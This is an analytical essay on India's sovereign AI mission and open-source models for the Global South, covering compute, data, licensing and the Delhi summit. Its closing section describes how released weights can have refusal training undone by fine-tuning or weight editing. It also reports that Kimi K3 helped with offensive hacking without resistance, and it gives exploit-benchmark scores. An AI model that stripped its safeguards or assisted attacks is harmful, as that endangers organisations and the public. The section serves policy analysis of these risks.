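In *DeepSeek, AI sovereignty, and India*, published the day before Vaishnaw launched the call, the software engineer Kailash Nadh (2025) made the best case against building a national model. He observed that strong models were already free to download and that better ones soon replaced them. If so, a national model would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished, and so would the chips that trained it. He wanted India to put its money into universities and research instead, and accepted that the results might take ten or twenty years.

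Amitabh Kant, a former head of NITI Aayog, also told Indian startups to embrace open-source technology, which he credited for DeepSeek's low cost, according to Outlook Business' *India Should Embrace Open-Source AI Models* (2025). He put that cost at $4.5 million, which is about $1 million too low. DeepSeek itself attributed the low cost to designing its algorithms, software and use of hardware together, a skill startups would not learn by downloading a model.

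Singh's answer to this camp is that India needs control over its models. Without its own foundation models, he told Voice&Data, India would "remain dependent on foreign models". India can keep using models it has already downloaded, so he and Nadh disagree about whether foreign laboratories will keep giving away their best work, and neither man can know that. Nadh's argument is stronger on price than on skills. He wants India to have people who can cope with whatever replaces today's models, and training a model from scratch is a good way to develop such people, even if the model is mediocre.

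Small models for Indian languages are cheaper to build, but they lack training data, a shortage that more GPUs cannot fix. Singh told Swissnex that English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles, while Hindi has 150,000 to 200,000 and some other Indian languages have only a few thousand. In Murali Krishnan's *India is reaching for its own world-class AI engine* (2025), Yash Shah, who works for a software company, said that an Indian model is worth having only if it works in those languages, and that most of them lack good training data. Another executive in the article, Utpal Vaishnav, thought India could produce a compact, world-class model in two or three years if it had patient investors and clear problems to solve. Spending money on recording and digitising speech may well do more than another thousand H100s to help a model answer a farmer's question about fertiliser.

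Palit and Kaur (2026), in *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, recommend that India build some of its own models in stages and also use open-source work from elsewhere. They note that India spends only about 0.6 per cent of its national income on research and development. The mission already closely resembles their proposal, since it backs large and small models and lets its builders borrow freely from published research.

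Others think India is spending far too little. One commentator said in The Secretariat's *DeepSeek And Ye Shall Find* that there is "pretty much nothing we can do without GPUs". Bloomberg put the cost of training the most advanced models at $100 million to $1 billion a run, and estimated that India had fewer than 80,000 high-end GPUs, about a hundredth of America's stock. BharatGen, the university-led project, planned a trillion-parameter model but was still waiting for government chips in June 2026. Earlier that year, Singh had said in Outlook Business' *India Has Become the World's Third Biggest AI Ecosystem* that at least 20,000 more GPUs were on the way, in addition to the mission's 38,000.

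Even with more chips, the builders would need to find a way to make money. Google was selling a Gemini subscription in India for Rs 199 a month, and OpenAI had offered one of its plans free for a year. Singh warned startups at a Bengaluru conference in June 2025 that government support "will not sustain them in the long run" and that they would have to compete with the best in the world. A year later Sarvam was raising about $300 million, after several of the largest funds had turned it down. By Bloomberg's figures, that would pay for three of the cheapest frontier training runs, or less than a third of the most expensive.

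## Open-source models and access for the Global South

Singh calls models and chips "means to an end". He told Voice&Data that the real test of his mission is whether some 500 million Indians who make little use of online services start using them, mostly by speaking in their own languages. He thinks other developing countries have the same need and that sharing models, data and computing power can help them meet it.

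### Singh's case for sharing

Singh makes his argument across several interviews from late 2025 and early 2026, starting with who controls AI. The American Bazaar, summarising a podcast he recorded at Davos, reports his view that a handful of countries or companies cannot shape AI's future alone. He was more careful when speaking to Swissnex. Nvidia controls much of the market for AI chips, he said, but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for its machines, so nobody has complete control. That is true, but a failure at any of the three companies could still cut off supply to a buyer in Nairobi.

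According to the show notes for Oxford Policy Pod's *From Safety to Impact* (2025), Singh discussed the risk of relying solely on Western models. At Davos, he called open models valuable but said countries could not depend completely on foreign systems while trust between governments was declining. He wanted India to have its own models for strategic and sensitive work.

Singh proposes sharing the expensive parts of AI development. In South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026), he described subsidised computing, open-source models and curated datasets as "a template for nations to become creators of AI, not just consumers". His best example is Bhashini, the government's language technology project, which eased the shortage of Indian-language text by asking native speakers to contribute samples that developers could use for training. Singh told Swissnex that countries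 in Africa and Southeast Asia could do the same.

If India should not depend on American or Chinese models, it is unclear why Kenya should depend on Indian ones. Singh's word "template" suggests that Kenya should copy India's method and build its own. That is consistent with his argument, but few small countries can afford it. Downloading an Indian model would be a reasonable compromise, since Kenya would then rely on India only for later versions.

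### The comparison with identity and payments

Singh bases the plan on three public systems. Aadhaar gives residents a digital identity, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between banks, and DigiLocker stores official documents. A lender can use all three to identify a customer, check certificates and send the money, without building any of them.

Singh told Voice&Data that the shared layers in AI are computing power, datasets and foundation models. The mission is building what he called "something like UPI for AI" on top of them, a service that connects applications to all three. The developer of a hospital tool could then use it without having to find chips, collect data or choose a model.

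The comparison with UPI works well for the cost of starting a business but less well for the cost of running one. A UPI payment is a short exchange of messages between banks, while every answer from a language model takes time on an expensive chip, so a model's running costs rise much faster with use. Singh accepts that serving the whole country would take far more than the mission's 38,000 GPUs, but he has not said who would pay once hundreds of millions of people were using the models.

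The comparison with UPI also supports shared infrastructure more than it supports open source. UPI widened access because banks agreed to connect to one system, and nobody had to download its code. A government could offer a closed model to every developer on the same terms.

9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* criticises India's digital "public" infrastructure for relying too heavily on private firms. The criticism also applies to the AI mission, because private companies own the chips it uses. Singh considers this a strength because the companies make the investment. But a smaller country that copied the scheme might struggle to attract enough suppliers.

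### From Modi's speech to the Delhi Declaration

Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source AI systems at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. "We must develop open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency," he said, according to the text published by his office. He also said the Global South was short of computing power, talent, data and money.

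To address the shortage of data, the mission opened AIKosh, an online repository of datasets, models and software tools, in March 2025. It held more than 400 databases in July, according to Storyboard18's *We are open to sharing our AI models with the Global South* (2025), and Singh put the figure at over 7,000 datasets the following February. These counts are a poor guide to how useful the datasets are. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open Source AI in India*, urged the government to make AIKosh meet minimum standards of quality and documentation. They warned that a dataset can be open in name but unusable if nobody has recorded where it came from or how it was labelled. The mission co-published their brief, and Singh wrote a foreword.

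S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, told a language technology conference in July 2025 that India was open to sharing its models with the Global South, after United Nations officials had shown interest. He argued that a system able to handle India's many languages should work almost anywhere. But Sarvam did not announce its large models until seven months later, and Storyboard18 reported no terms for the offer.

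Those models may have made the offer partly unnecessary. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, reports that Sarvam released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them without asking. Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK, had complained in Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* that they came under a proprietary licence and called this "open washing". Sarvam may have changed the licence between the launch and the release of the weights. Whatever the licence, a model trained for Hindi and Tamil is of limited help to a Swahili speaker, who would probably gain more from India's methods for collecting speech.

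In February 2026 the Delhi summit produced a declaration that supports openness only in part. According to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help AI systems spread and adapt. The words "where appropriate" let each government decide when openness is wise, and the word "applications" does not commit them to releasing models. The signatories also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources.

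Singh told Swissnex that 92 countries had endorsed the declaration. The official list has 90 countries, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States, China, Russia and 12 African countries, but not Nigeria or South Africa. The mild wording probably helped attract so many. On the summit's last day, the White House official Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", Computer Weekly reported.

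China is also competing with India for this role. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, has said that open-source AI lets China help the Global South develop its own AI, according to Batra. Xi Jinping made a similar pitch to the BRICS group of emerging economies in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) compared it with India's attempt to find a path between Washington and Beijing. Chinese laboratories have much stronger open models than Indian ones do. India's advantage, if it has one, is its experience with many languages and tight budgets.

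### Chips, electricity and skilled staff

Free model weights do not provide any of what Modi said the Global South lacked, except perhaps some of the data, indirectly. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

The size of the best open models makes this a practical problem. Moonshot AI announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in *Kimi K3*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model fills 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, the top of the foreign price range Singh quotes, renting them all year would cost about $470,000, excluding staff. A clinic could instead pay a hosting company for each answer, but it would depend on that company. Smaller models run on a laptop or a phone and may be good enough for many tasks,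 such as reading out crop prices.

This objection applies more strongly to open source alone than to Singh's whole plan, which also includes computing power and data. But India's experience suggests that subsidised chips are not enough either. Gupta and colleagues report that demand for the government's computing power was below supply, yet BharatGen was still waiting for chips months later. Both could be true if the spare chips were too old or too scattered for a large training run.

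Participants in the brief's workshops pointed to a lack of steady funding in India and the Global South. A team needs money to adapt a model, fix security faults and keep skilled engineers after the first demonstration. Gupta and colleagues also found that some Indian officials assumed open systems were insecure, or that nobody would maintain something free. Large technology companies could offer these officials a product bundled with support, cloud credits and training.

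There is little evidence of actual use. Mittal cites a survey by India's competition regulator in which 76 per cent of Indian startups built their applications on open-source technologies. That figure could include ordinary programming tools, so it does not show how many startups run open-weight models. Sarvam's decision to sell access to Chinese models suggests that it expects Indian customers for them. In early 2026, India's statistics office adopted an open standard that lets AI agents query its data directly.

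Comparable figures for other developing countries are hard to find. Singh told Swissnex that a platform launched around the summit already listed more than 80 uses of AI from 30 countries, but he did not say how many relied on open models. The Malaysian model built on DeepSeek's V3 shows that a developer outside the richest countries can adapt a large open model, but it is little evidence of what a country with an unreliable electricity supply could do.

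Singh's most direct answer to unequal access is a shared pool of computing power for the Global South. He hoped to have a framework ready for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and said it would need support from institutions such as the United Nations and the World Bank. In October 2026 India joined a programme with the International Telecommunication Union as one of ten pilot countries, to share its approach to computing, data and public digital systems, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). Such exchanges may help officials avoid mistakes, but countries without chips will still need funding to buy them.

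### Misuse of open weights

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. They can train the model further on examples in which it complies, or edit the weights to suppress refusals, as in Ko's test with a Qwen model. A company can monitor a closed model for abuse and cut off users, but it can't do either for copies of released weights on other people's machines. Gupta and colleagues cite WizardLM 2, which Microsoft withdrew because it had not tested the model thoroughly for toxic output. People had already downloaded it and shared copies.

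Singh is not known to have replied directly to this objection. In his foreword to the brief he acknowledged "quality assurance, security, and governance challenges" in open-source AI, but he did not mention the removal of safeguards. According to Oxford Policy Pod's notes, he argued for global rules that put responsible use ahead of restrictions on development. The notes are in the hosts' words, so they are a rough guide to his position.

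Rules on use work best when the authorities can find the user. An Indian regulator can punish a bank whose chatbot leaks records or a hospital whose tool gives dangerous advice, but it can do little about an anonymous criminal abroad who runs an altered model on rented chips. Restrictions on Indian developers would not stop that criminal either, because the strongest open models are made in other countries. Singh's preference for rules on use therefore makes more sense for India than it would for China, where the government could require a laboratory to make its model less dangerous before release.

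Some open models have few effective safeguards for attackers to remove. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The Decoder reported that K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not block such work and it helped without resistance.

Moonshot tried a different safeguard with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The new model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the security material and tasks included.

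Moonshot's in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

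| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, probably because a model that learns to program well also learns much of what it needs to attack programs. One advantage of this method over training a model to refuse is that an attacker cannot unlock a skill the model never learned. An attacker could still try to teach it that skill with further training, and the scores do not measure how hard that would be.

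Moonshot said it did not want open models to push hacking ability beyond what closed models already offered, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. That could help an Indian hospital or a Kenyan ministry with ageing software, if it has someone who can run the model and fix the flaws it finds. Criminals need fewer resources, because one working attack may succeed against many organisations. They could also choose DeepSeek's open model, which scored higher on the same test, so one company's restraint does little unless its competitors show restraint too.
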